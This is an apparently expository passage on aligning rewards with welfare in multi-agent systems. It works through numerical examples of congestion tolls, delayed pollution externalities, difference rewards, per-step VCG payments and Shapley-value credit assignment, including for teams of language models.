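The marginal externality does not have this problem, because it depends on current traffic and not on how traffic responds to tolls. It is 1 on the full road and 0 on the empty one. If the tolls start at 3 and 0 and each update moves them a tenth of the way toward the marginal externality, the difference between them falls below 1 at the seventh update and traffic begins to return. Both tolls end at 1/2. The example depends on badly chosen starting tolls, since a planner who began with no tolls would already have the best flow.

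### Whole drivers and several equilibria

A derivative is a poor guide when an agent cannot make a small change. An agent either pulls a lever or doesn't, so the planner has to compare whole actions. A toll can still charge each driver for the full delay that one more driver causes to the others on a link. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, studied such tolls for a finite number of drivers. With these tolls, the best equilibrium is optimal. But on roads where travel time rises linearly with the number of drivers, total travel time in the worst equilibrium can be 3 times the optimum, compared with 2.5 times without tolls.

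Their example has two drivers, and each road costs a driver x, the number of drivers using it. The total cost in the worst equilibrium is 2 without tolls and 6 with them. One layout that gives these totals has a direct road for each driver, plus a detour over two other links and the other driver's direct road. If both drivers take their detours, each uses three links alone and pays 3. A driver who switched to the direct road would share it and pay 2 plus a toll of 1, which saves nothing. Without the toll, the driver would save 1 and so would switch.

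This bad equilibrium looks fragile. If one driver went back, the other would save 4 by doing the same, and they would reach the optimum. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that in any game that reaches the worst possible ratio, every agent is also indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in an optimal arrangement. The poor worst case also matters less in heavy traffic. Paccagnan and colleagues cite a result that, on a fixed network, these tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows.

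Several equilibria can also exist when agents choose amounts. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) describes an earlier pricing scheme by Sandholm, in which agents always pay their current externality. If the agents harm one another, as in traffic, they reach the best outcome from any starting point. This can fail when agents benefit one another. Suppose two agents each choose an effort between 0 and 1, effort costs 1 per unit, and each agent gains 1.5x_1x_2. Welfare is 1 if both choose full effort and 0 if neither makes any. But when both efforts are zero, a small increase by one agent does not benefit the other. The marginal externality is therefore zero, so the planner offers no subsidy and both agents stay at zero effort. Sandholm's result does not apply because the social cost is not convex.

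Harms that rise abruptly can cause the same problem. *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (2021) gives an example in which the harm from an extra passenger jumps once 12% of passengers have made the same choice. Under the Pigouvian tax, the example has three equilibria, in which 6%, 12% and 100% of passengers make that choice. In simulations, passengers who responded to one another in turn sometimes ended in a high-cost equilibrium even when they had started elsewhere.

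### What the planner has to observe

To compute e_i in general, the planner needs the slope of each agent's private cost at its current action. On a road network, it needs only the traffic on each link and the slope of the link's cost. Maheshwari and colleagues leave open how to estimate the missing quantities from the agents' actions alone.

The price supplies part of the answer. Once an agent has settled on an amount inside its range, the slope of its private cost is −p_i, so

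e_i − p_i = ∂Φ/∂x_i

The planner can therefore move each price according to the slope of the social cost. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that this rule leads to the best outcome even if the planner doesn't know the agents' private costs. The proof's conditions rule out games like the one in which prices moved away from zero, and the planner must know a safe set of prices to stay within.

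The planner must still know the slope of the social cost. This slope is easy to find in Vasileiou and colleagues' simulations, where the social cost is the squared distance from a target. If the social cost is instead the sum of private costs, its slope includes the harm that agent i does to everyone else, which the planner cannot infer from agent i's response to a price.

*Computing Optimal Tolls in Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2015) proves that observing which roads drivers take is not enough to find the best tolls. Two networks with two roads each show why. In network A, the travel time on road 1 equals the share of drivers on it, and the travel time on road 2 is always 1. In network B, the travel time on road 1 is always 1, and the travel time on road 2 is 1 plus the share of drivers on it. In both networks, everyone takes road 1 if there are no tolls, and a toll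 on road 1 equivalent to 0.5 units of time moves half the drivers to road 2. Every other toll also produces the same traffic in both networks, so a planner cannot tell them apart from traffic counts. But the 0.5 toll lowers total travel time from 1 to 0.75 in network A and raises it from 1 to 1.25 in network B. The paper shows that a planner who also observes total travel time can find the best tolls after a manageable number of trials.

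## Effects that arrive later, through the environment or through what others learn

A toll based on current traffic works well if each queue clears before the next drivers arrive, but waste in a river takes longer to clear. Suppose a factory can gain 1.5 by dumping a unit of waste, which reaches a fishery at the next step and causes a loss of 1. From each step to the next, 80% of the waste remains in the water, so the fishery then loses 0.8, 0.64 and so on, for a total loss of 5. The one-step external effect is still zero, because the fishery loses nothing at the step when the factory dumps the waste.

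To include this harm, we can replace each agent's reward with its long-run value Q:

Ext_i(s, **a**) = Σ_{j≠i} [ Q_j(s, a_i, **a**_−i) − Q_j(s, b_i, **a**_−i) ]

The long-run external effect is the change in the others' expected returns if agent i takes action a_i now instead of the baseline b_i, and everyone follows their usual policies afterwards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, dumping has a long-run external effect of −(0.9 + 0.9² × 0.8 + 0.9³ × 0.8² + …), or about −3.2. The factory gains 1.5, so welfare falls by about 1.7. As in the one-step case, adding the long-run effect to the factory's own value gives an aligned reward because the baseline term does not depend on what the factory does.

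### How much a later harm counts

A harm of 10 that arrives 20 steps later counts as 10 × 0.9²⁰ = 1.22 if the discount factor γ is 0.9, and as 8.18 if γ is 0.99. Designers often choose γ to make learning faster or more stable, and that choice can remove most of a delayed harm from the measure. Using shorter steps without changing γ also reduces the measured harm. If a designer divides each step into ten and keeps γ at 0.99, the same harm arrives after 200 steps and counts as 1.34.

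The agent and the planner may also discount differently. A planner could charge the factory 3.2 when it dumps the waste, or charge it for each loss as the fishery suffers it. The two options are equivalent to a factory with a γ of 0.9. To a factory with a γ of 0.5, the later charges are worth only 0.83, so it would still gain a net 0.67 by dumping the waste, whereas the immediate charge would stop it.

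### One defection with two possible futures

An agent can bear part of the delayed harm it causes. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse two learning agents whose shared environment is either productive or degraded. An agent that cooperates lowers its own reward by c and raises the other agent's by b_A in the productive state or b_B in the degraded one. The next state is productive if both cooperate and degraded if either defects.

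Suppose c is 1, b_A is 3 and b_B is 1.5, and both agents cooperate in both states. An agent that defects once in the productive state saves 1 immediately, but at the next step it receives 1.5 less from the other's cooperation. If 1.5γ is more than 1, defecting lowers its own total discounted reward, so self-interest is enough to make it look after the environment. This inequality is an instance of Geng and colleagues' general condition for this kind of cooperation to be stable, γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

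The other agent's losses are still missing from the defector's reward. With γ at 0.9, the other agent loses 3 immediately and 1.5 at the next step, so the long-run external effect is −4.35. But suppose the agents cooperate only in the productive state. After one defection they both defect forever, and the other agent loses 3 immediately and 2 at every later step, for an external effect of −21. The action and the environment are the same in both cases, so a long-run external effect always depends on what everyone does afterwards. (Geng and colleagues found the second pattern fragile when agents sometimes act at random. In their simulations, agents that began by defecting learned to cooperate in both states.)

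### Balancing today's traffic

A routing example from Wolpert and Tumer shows that ignoring delayed effects can raise costs even with a single router. At each step, the router sends one packet down link A or link B. If x is the share of the last 1,000 packets that took link A, a packet costs x² on link A and 1 − x on link B. A common method called load balancing minimises the cost of the network's current traffic. Here it keeps the cost per packet equal on the two links, at about 0.382 when x = 0.618.

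Load balancing does not account for the cost that each packet adds to later ones. An extra packet on link A raises that link's load by 1/1,000 for the next 1,000 steps. This adds 2x/1,000 to the cost of each of about 1,000x later packets, a total of 2x², or 0.76 under load balancing. An extra packet on link B adds only 1 − x, or 0.38. The router should therefore use link A less than it does under load balancing. The average cost, x³ + (1 − x)², is lowest at about x = 0.549, where it is 0.369. Allowing for small fluctuations in x, Wolpert and Tumer show that the average cost per packet is at least 0.380 under load balancing and at most 0.371 under the best rule.

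### Effect sets

Wolpert and Tumer's general solution is to identify everything an action can affect. An agent's effect set at a given time contains all later states, of any agent, that would change if the first agent's state at that time changed. To calculate the difference reward, they clamp the agent's action and its whole effect set to zero.

A small example shows why clamping the action alone isn't enough. Suppose a factory gains 2 by dumping waste, after which an angler catches 6 fish instead of 10. Welfare is 8 if the factory dumps and 10 if it does not. We can calculate the factory's difference reward in three ways:

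| What the designer subtracts | Factory dumps | Factory does not dump |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare with only the factory's action clamped | 8 − 6 = 2 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Welfare with the whole effect set clamped | 8 − 0 = 8 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Welfare in a rerun without dumping | 8 − 10 = −2 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

The first method removes the dumping from the record but leaves the angler's catch at 6, as if the waste had not caused the poor catch, so it rewards the factory for dumping. The other two methods give the factory a higher reward for not dumping, by exactly the difference in welfare.

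Clamping the effect set doesn't require a model of the river, because the designer never has to work out what the angler would have caught. Wolpert and Tumer consider this a crucial strength. But the resulting numbers don't measure harm, because the factory's 8 and 10 include the angler's whole catch. A rerun isolates the change the factory caused.

### What the routers' reward left out

In a large network, a single routing decision may slightly affect almost everything that happens later. For their experiments, Wolpert and Tumer therefore used a rough estimate of the effect set that ignored two ways a router's decision affects other routers. The decision changes the other routers' rewards, which changes what they learn to do. It also changes the traffic they see, which may lead them to send their own packets elsewhere.

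They also ignored the effect of current traffic on later costs, so that routers could receive their rewards soon after acting. With this simplification, a router that knew every load and maximised its reward would be doing load balancing, which Wolpert and Tumer had shown to be suboptimal over time. In their experiments, the savings over shortest-path routing therefore came from a reward that counted only immediate effects on other traffic.

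Wolpert and Tumer point out that leaving out a weak effect can be reasonable, because including it may add more noise to the reward than useful information. But this argument is about how easily agents learn, and a weak effect on each of many agents may still add up to a large harm.

### When other agents respond

The channels that Wolpert and Tumer ignored raise the question of whether an agent's external effect should include the changes it causes in what other agents do. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of an action's effect passes through such changes. It builds on *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which introduced a measure of the effect that passes through a chosen set of agents.

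In one example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override them. The clinician accepted a recommendation at step 10, and the treatment eventually failed. Overriding it with a different treatment would have given an estimated 82% chance of success.

They measure this effect in two stages, first keeping the original treatment at step 10 but replacing all later actions with those the clinician and the AI would have taken after the override. This alone raises the chance of success to 37.4%. Changing the treatment at step 10 as well adds the other 44.6 percentage points. About 46% of the effect therefore passes through later actions, and the rest through the patient's condition. These figures depend on assumptions about how chance events would have turned out, because different causal models can fit the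 same data and give different answers.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses might deserve only 73.5% of the blame. That seems a reasonable measure of blame, but an aligned reward has to include the other 26.5% too, because the patient's recovery also depends on it.

Their method keeps every agent's policy fixed, so it includes agents' responses to new observations but not their learning. Learning can reverse the sign of an effect. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other agent gets −1. Suppose agent 1 always cooperates and agent 2 always defects, for a total of 1 per step. If agent 1 defects once in retaliation, the total falls to 0. But if agent 2 learns from this to cooperate, and agent 1 goes back to cooperating, the total is 2 at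 every later step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, retaliating changes welfare by −1 + 9 = 8, whereas we would calculate −1 if we held agent 2's policy fixed.

### Agents that shape what others learn

Researchers have built agents that account for their influence on others' learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), "naive" agents learn from one episode of a game at a time, while learning-aware agents learn from their return over many episodes, during which their co-players are also learning. This longer return includes the effect that changing a co-player's policy has on the agent's own later rewards, but leaves out the effect on the co-player's return.

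In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, the learning-aware agents learned to extort naive agents, which means getting them to cooperate on unfair terms. Suppose, for illustration, that the naive agent always cooperates and the extorting agent cooperates in five rounds out of seven. The extorting agent then averages 9/7 per round and the naive agent 3/7. The naive agent's average is 3/7 higher than under mutual defection and 4/7 lower than under mutual cooperation. Whether the extorting agent helped or harmed it therefore depends on the baseline, which here is a whole course of learning instead of a single action.

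Meulemans and colleagues found a similar pattern in a two-player version of Cleanup. Learning-aware agents got naive agents to do more of the cleaning, yet the naive agents earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods. Two learning-aware agents cooperated with each other if their training had also included naive agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other.

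*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) obtained cooperation without separate naive and learning-aware agents. The agents played half of their 100-round games against each other and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. They did not know which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to infer it from the opponent's moves and adapt during the game. Adapting in this way made them open to extortion, and when two such agents tried to extort each other, both became more cooperative. Without the fixed strategies, or when told whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting.

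These agents adapt within a game without changing their neural networks' weights. Formally, each follows a fixed policy that depends on the history of play. If the state includes that history, the long-run value Q already includes the adaptation. But if an agent adapted in the same way by updating its weights, its policy would change and Q would omit the adaptation. Counting a harm in one case but not the other would be odd, so a measure meant for aligning rewards should include learning wherever the designer can predict it. Predicting it requires a model of how the other agents learn, which the designer may not have.

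### Paying at every step

Ng and colleagues propose a way to charge agents for delayed effects when the agents must supply the values. Their method applies the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism at every step to the agents' reported valuations of the possible joint actions. Each agent's net result for the step is its reward minus its Clarke payment.

For this to work, an agent's valuation has to look ahead. Ng and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two agents at the entrance to a tunnel that only one can enter. At the end is a treasure worth 100 to agent 1 and 90 to agent 2. (An agent that plans 50 steps ahead would value entering at zero if the treasure were 100 steps away. By the same logic, if a harm lies beyond its victim's planning horizon, the victim won't report it and nobody will pay for it.) The result depends on whether each agent takes the other into account:

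| Who models the other agent? | Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 reports | Who enters | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 90 | Agent 1 | 90 |
| Only agent 1 | 10 | 90 | Agent 2 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 0 | Agent 1 | 0 |

In the second row, agent 1 predicts that it will have to pay 90, subtracts this from 100 and reports 10. Agent 2 then wins, although the treasure is worth less to it. In the third row, the right agent wins again. Ng and colleagues put its net gain at 10, but their own formula, reward minus payment, gives 100.

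Agent 1's mistake in the second row is to subtract the payment for the decision it is reporting on, which the mechanism will charge anyway. Ng and colleagues' general definition subtracts only later payments. In simplified notation, agent i's valuation v_i of joint action **a** after history h is

q_i(h, **a**) = E[ r_i + q_i(h′, **a**∗) ]

c_i(h, **a**) = E[ p_i(h′) + c_i(h′, **a**∗) ]

v_i(h, **a**) = q_i(h, **a**) − c_i(h, **a**)

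Here h′ is the history one step later, **a**∗ is the joint action the mechanism will pick at that step, and p_i(h′) is what agent i will pay then. The first line adds up expected rewards, and the second adds up expected future payments. Both are zero beyond the agent's planning horizon, so we can calculate them by working backwards from the last step.

### A factory with two units to give out

Ng and colleagues work through an example in which a factory makes one unit of a perishable product at each of two steps. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each want one unit and value it at 100, 80 and 60. Agent 3 arrives in time for the second unit only. If agent 1 takes the first unit, agent 2 will have to outbid agent 3 for the second and pay 60. If agent 2 takes the first, agent 1 will have to pay 60. If the first unit goes to agent 3 and spoils, agent 1 will outbid agent 2 and pay 80. The valuations at the first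 step are therefore:

| First unit goes to | Agent 1's valuation | Agent 2's valuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 120 |
| Agent 2 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Agent 3 | 100 − 80 = 20 | 0 | 20 |

Agents 1 and 2 tie for the first unit. Whichever of them wins it pays 60, because the other has to compete with agent 3 later. The price includes this delayed effect, and agent 1 ends up with 40 and agent 2 with 20 whichever of them wins.

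Simpler valuations don't work as well. If each agent assumes it can have a unit whenever it likes, all three first actions tie, and the mechanism may waste the first unit on agent 3. Total reward is then 100 instead of 180. If agents predict who will win but leave out future payments, whoever goes first pays nothing. Agent 2 can then report 81 instead of 80 for going first, which breaks the tie in its favour and leaves it with 80, when the tie could have left it with 20.

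Ng and colleagues prove that, with the full valuations, an agent does best by reporting honestly if all the others do. This is weaker than the one-shot result, in which honesty is best whatever the others report. The proof also assumes that every agent knows how the environment behaves and can predict everyone's future valuations, which it needs to calculate its own payments. Ng and colleagues call these "extreme assumptions" and propose that real agents learn approximations from experience. They prove that no agent loses by taking part if all valuations are at least zero, which may not hold for an agent that is mainly harmed by what others do.

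The mechanism has another limitation if welfare is the sum of rewards. Ng and colleagues subtract payments from welfare, as if the money disappeared, so the mechanism favours actions that lead to lower payments later. Suppose the agents can prepare one of two items to allocate at the next step. Item X is worth 100 to agent 1 and 60 to agent 2, and item Y is worth 50 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2. Agent 1 would get either item but would pay 60 for X and nothing for Y, so it values preparing X at 40 and preparing Y at 50. Agent 2 would get neither item, so it values preparing either at zero. The mechanism therefore prepares Y, although X would produce twice as much reward. If the payments go to somebody whose welfare counts, this choice lowers welfare by 50.

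### A polluting agent with and without a subsidy

Helou simulated a delayed externality with one agent and one principal, who can pay the agent. The agent travels along a line towards a goal and is rewarded for arriving quickly. It has three actions: a fast move that pollutes heavily, a slow move that pollutes moderately, and a detour that lowers the agent's reward but removes some of the pollution that has built up. Pollution is part of the state. It lowers the principal's reward at every step and again at the end of the episode, but does not affect the agent's reward.

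The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state by trial and error. Without payments, it mostly chose the fast move, and pollution accumulated. In a second condition, the principal paid a fixed subsidy for each detour, set to offset the reward the agent lost by taking it. The agent then took more detours, especially early in each episode. Helou's two plots show higher average welfare and less pollution at the end of episodes with the subsidy, but the paper does not state the size of either change.

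The simulation shows that a simple payment can lead an agent that ignored a delayed harm to learn to reduce it. Because it is a single small simulation, it cannot show how often this would work or how large the gain would be in other environments. It also did not test the paper's main proposal, in which the principal has to learn what payments to offer, because Helou set the subsidy using the agent's known costs.

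A fixed subsidy could also do harm in a slightly different environment. Suppose a detour lowers the agent's reward by 1, the subsidy is 1.2, and removing pollution prevents later harm of 3. When there is pollution, the agent takes the detour and welfare rises by 2. When the environment is already clean, the agent still gains 0.2 from the detour, but welfare falls by 1. A subsidy equal to the detour's long-run external effect in each state would be 3 in the first case and zero in the second, so the agent would take the detour only when it raised welfare.

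## Adding up effects across agents

Helou's simulation had one polluter and one victim. With more agents, a designer may want to know a group's total effect, or how much of that total to attribute to each member. Measuring each agent's effect on each other agent and adding up the results works only if the effects do not depend on one another.

### A table of effects

Suppose factories A, B and C stand in that order along a river. Each can raise its output from three units to five, which gains it 4. The extra waste costs the next factory downstream 6 and the one after that 2. If all three expand, their effects are:

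| Effect of | on A | on B | on C | Total on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory A | 4 | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| Factory B | 0 | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| Factory C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total from others | 0 | −6 | −8 | −14 |

Each entry is the change in the column factory's reward when the row factory expands instead of staying at three units, while the others do what they actually do. The diagonal shows each factory's effect on itself. Excluding the diagonal, each row adds up to the external effect that factory causes, and each column adds up to the effect it suffers from the others. Factory A causes the most harm and suffers none, while factory C suffers the most and causes none. When all three expand, welfare changes by −2, the sum of the 12 they gain for themselves and their total external effect of −14.

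The entries add up because the effects are separable, meaning that each factory's reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one factory's output:

r_j(**a**) = Σ_i f_ij(a_i)

Factory A then costs factory C the same 2 whether or not factory B expands. If the waste from A and B reacted to form something more poisonous, A's effect on C would depend on B's output, and the table's total could be wrong.

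### When every agent is necessary

Escape Room shows how wrong the total can be. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the game in versions for different numbers of agents. In the three-agent version, the door opens only if two agents pull the lever, so the highest possible total reward is 8 (10 for the agent that leaves, less 1 for each of the others). Hua and colleagues' tax method reached 8.

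Let agents 1 and 2 pull the lever while agent 3 goes to the door. With staying put as the baseline, the effects are:

| Effect of | on agent 1 | on agent 2 | on agent 3 | Total on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (lever) | −1 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Agent 2 (lever) | 0 | −1 | 11 | 11 |
| Agent 3 (door) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If agent 1 had stayed put, agent 3 would have walked to a closed door and got −1 instead of 10, so agent 1's effect on agent 3 is 11. Agent 2's effect on agent 3 is also 11. Agent 3 has no effect on the others, because they lose reward for pulling the lever whether or not anybody leaves. The table's entries sum to 30, but welfare is only 8 higher than if everyone had stayed put. Each agent is necessary for the escape, so the sum counts the escape three times.

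Measuring instead from the case where everyone stays put doesn't help. If only one agent then moves, it loses 1 and nobody else is affected, so three such effects add up to −3.

Paying each agent its external effect still gives it the right incentive. A lever-puller that receives 11 ends up with 10, which is what welfare would lose if it didn't pull. But the two payments total 22, and the game produces only 8. This is a problem if the agents have to fund the payments, since agent 3 would be left with −12 after paying the other two, but not if a designer writes the agents' rewards and can hand out as many points as necessary.

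### When any agent is sufficient

Now suppose two factories share a lake with a fishery that earns its owner 10, and the waste from either factory would kill all the fish. If both pollute, the fishery earns nothing, and it would still earn nothing if only one factory stopped. Each factory's external effect is therefore 0, and an official who charged each factory for its effect would collect nothing, even though the two factories together have an effect of −10.

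The zeros are correct for each factory considered separately, because one factory can't save the fish by stopping alone. If each factory gains 2 by polluting, welfare is 10 when neither pollutes, 2 when one does and 4 when both do. A factory that stops while the other continues therefore lowers welfare from 4 to 2. If each factory is charged for its external effect, both polluting is an equilibrium. Neither polluting is also an equilibrium, because a factory that started alone would have to pay 10.

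To find the harm the two factories cause together, one has to change both actions at once, as if the factories were a single agent. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that agents can each pursue their own objectives competently and still produce inefficient or unstable results together, and that researchers therefore need to study whole populations as well as single agents.

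### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a group's total effect among its members. Everyone starts at the baseline, and the agents switch to their actual actions one at a time. Each agent's contribution is the change in welfare when it switches. The contributions depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages them over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

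Here n is the number of agents, C runs over every group that does not include agent i, and v(C) is the change in welfare when only the members of C have switched. The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of C, and no other agents, switch before agent i.

In Escape Room, the first two agents to switch each lower welfare by 1, whoever they are, and the third raises it by 10. Across all possible orders, each agent comes first, second and third equally often, so its Shapley value is (−1 − 1 + 10)/3 = 8/3. In the polluters' case, leaving out what the factories gain, the first to pollute causes a loss of 10 and the second causes none, so each has a Shapley value of −5.

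The shares add up to the total effects, 8 and −10, but they still depend on the baseline. If staying in the room reduced each agent's reward by 1, the escape would improve on the baseline by 11 instead of 8, and each share would be 11/3.

Only this rule has all four properties listed in *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2013): the shares add up to the total, agents in interchangeable positions get equal shares, an agent that never changes anything gets nothing, and an agent's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each.

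The last property allows a designer to fill in the whole table of effects by dividing up each agent's reward separately. *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing* (2024) uses a table like this for agents that share data, in which the contributions to each agent's utility add up to that utility. For Escape Room, the method gives:

| Effect of | on agent 1 | on agent 2 | on agent 3 | Row total |
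|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (lever) | −1 | 0 | 11/3 | 8/3 |
| Agent 2 (lever) | 0 | −1 | 11/3 | 8/3 |
| Agent 3 (door) | 0 | 0 | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| Column total | −1 | −1 | 10 | 8 |

Each column now sums to the reward that agent received, and each row sums to that agent's Shapley value. The table also gives a set of transfers that the agents can fund from their own rewards. If agent 3 transfers 11/3 to each of the others, all three end up with 8/3.

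### What the Shapley value costs

As a reward, an agent's Shapley value need not be aligned. Suppose the official charges the factories their Shapley shares of the harm, so that a factory pays 5 if both pollute and 10 if it pollutes alone. When each gains 2 from polluting, each stops whatever the other does, and welfare reaches 10. This is better than the aligned charge, which could leave them both polluting. But suppose that factory 1 gains 9 from polluting and factory 2 gains 3:

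| Who pollutes? | Welfare | Factory 1 after the charge | Factory 2 after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only factory 1 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| Only factory 2 | 3 | 0 | −7 |
| Both | 12 | 4 | −2 |

It is now best for both to pollute, since their combined gains of 12 exceed the fishery's loss of 10. But factory 2 would lose 2 by polluting, so it stops. Factory 1 then faces the whole charge of 10 and stops too, and welfare ends up at 10. If each factory's charge had equaled its external effect, both would have kept polluting once they had started.

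Other ways of dividing total welfare among agents can fail too. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, Marden and Wierman (2013) studied reward rules that use only local information, work at any scale and always give agents rewards that add up to total welfare. They proved that no such rule can guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium. Guaranteeing an equilibrium in which agents do not randomise requires computing a Shapley value. Both limits disappear if the rewards can also depend on an added state variable.

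Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, argue that a designer of artificial agents has no reason to make their rewards add up to welfare. They study problems such as sending drones to watch the edge of a wildfire, where a location's value counts once however many drones watch it. Suppose location X is worth 10 and location Y is worth 4. Drone 1 can reach only X, while drone 2 can reach either. Under the Shapley value, two drones at X get 5 each, so drone 2 goes there and leaves Y unwatched, for a total of 10. If each drone's reward is what it adds to the total, drone 2 gets nothing for joining drone 1 at X and 4 for watching Y, so it goes to Y and the total is 14.

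Even with aligned rewards, agents can get stuck in a poor equilibrium. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that a reward rule using only local information faces a trade-off. If the rule always makes the best allocation an equilibrium, its worst equilibrium may achieve only half of the best total. A rule can raise that guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but then its best equilibrium may also achieve only 63%. Agents can avoid this trade-off if they also learn, roughly, the value of the most valuable unwatched location.

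Either rule can have the better worst case, depending on the problem. In a cost-sharing example with 20 agents, *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) finds that the best possible rule improves on the Shapley value by a factor of 1.17 and on marginal contributions by 1.45, so the Shapley value does better there. Marden and Roughgarden note in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation* that Shapley rewards often lead to equilibria close to the best outcome.

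*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) favours marginal contributions over Shapley values for dividing a platform's fixed budget among contributors. In its model, each contributor decides whether taking part is worth a private cost, and adds less value the more contributors there already are. If the platform pays them in proportion to their Shapley values, there may be no stable set of participants, because somebody always wants to join or leave. If it bases payments on marginal contributions, a stable set always exists. When each cost is small compared with the budget, every stable set also achieves at least about half the value of the best set the platform could have paid for. No deterministic rule can guarantee more than half if it does not depend on private costs.

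Marginal contributions fit the platform's budget because diminishing returns keep their sum at or below the total value. In Escape Room, where the agents need one another, the marginal contributions add up to 30, while the total value is 8.

### Shapley values in multi-agent learning

An agent among n can join 2^(n−1) different groups, counting the empty one, so the Shapley value soon becomes too expensive to compute exactly. With 20 agents, the formula has 524,288 terms for each of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, estimate it for teams that receive a single shared reward. They replace welfare in the formula with the long-run value Q, so that agent i's contribution to a group C is

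Q(s, **a**_C∪{i}) − Q(s, **a**_C)

where **a**_C is the actions of the group's members. A neural network predicts this difference directly, with zeros in place of the actions of agents outside the group. The method averages the predictions over a few randomly chosen groups and trains each agent to raise its own average.

Wang and colleagues tested the Shapley method in three simulations. In one, three predators chase a prey, and a predator's credit should probably be higher when it is closer to the prey. The correlation between credit and closeness was 0.32 with the Shapley method, compared with 0.13 for COMA, a method based on difference rewards, and about 0.05 or less for three others. In another, up to 20 cars have to cross four connected junctions without colliding. They succeeded in 87.0% of runs with the Shapley method and 85.3% with COMA. On the easiest version, with one junction,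 the Shapley method did slightly worse than the best alternative.

These gains are modest. The training only requires the agents' estimated shares to add up to the team's reward, and many incorrect divisions would also meet that requirement. Moghaddasi's wildfire critics had a similar problem.

The argument for the method also depends on alignment. Wang and colleagues reason that if each agent maximises its own share, the team maximises the total, because the shares add up to it. The factories with gains of 9 and 3 are a counterexample. Their shares of the change in welfare add up to 2 when both pollute, but factory 2 raises its own share from −2 to 0 by stopping. The example still satisfies the paper's assumption that groups do at least as well together as apart. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reach only a local maximum in practice.

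The later *SHAQ* (2021) combines the Shapley value with Q-learning and proves that the method converges to the best joint policy if the weights it uses to assign credit meet a certain condition. If all the agents act optimally, each gets an equal share of the total value, whatever its role. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) relies on the theory of convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one contained in it. In these games, no group could get more by leaving than the sum of its members' Shapley values. This makes the division stable, but it does not show that each agent will choose the best action.

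Researchers have since applied Shapley shares to teams of language models. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes turning each model's share into a training signal for that model. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines three rewards: a team-wide reward for a correct answer, a reward based on each agent's Shapley credit, and a reward for using tools well.

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has language models negotiate payments, with prompts telling them to estimate their Shapley values. In the two-agent Escape Room, the total reward is 9 and each agent's share is 4.5, so the agent at the door should pay 5.5 to the other agent. In experiments, agents with the full set of prompts cooperated and agreed on divisions close to this one. Agents with prompts that covered only whether to ask for or offer payment also cooperated, but they often divided the reward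 unfairly.

However, the paper's formula for the final division contains an error. Every term uses an agent's marginal contribution to the whole group, whereas the Shapley value uses its contribution to each smaller group. Because the weights add up to 1, the formula just gives the agent's marginal contribution to the whole group. With staying put as the baseline, each agent gets 10, for a total of 20, but there is only 9 to divide.

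### Groups that affect other groups

The Shapley formula assumes that a group's value depends only on its own members. In many settings, that value also depends on how the other agents are grouped. Suppose agents 1 and 2 form a team to clean the water in a game like Cleanup, and agent 3's harvest rises from 2 to 5. Agent 3's value has changed even though it is still on its own.

Economists model externalities between groups of agents with partition function games, in which a group's value V(S, π) depends on both the group S and the partition π, the way all the agents divide into groups. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which externalities are positive if a group gains whenever two other groups merge, and negative if it loses. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* traces negative externalities to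 shared resources and conflicting goals, and positive ones to goals that partly overlap. Here the cause of an externality is a merger, whereas in the rest of the literature on learning agents it is an action.

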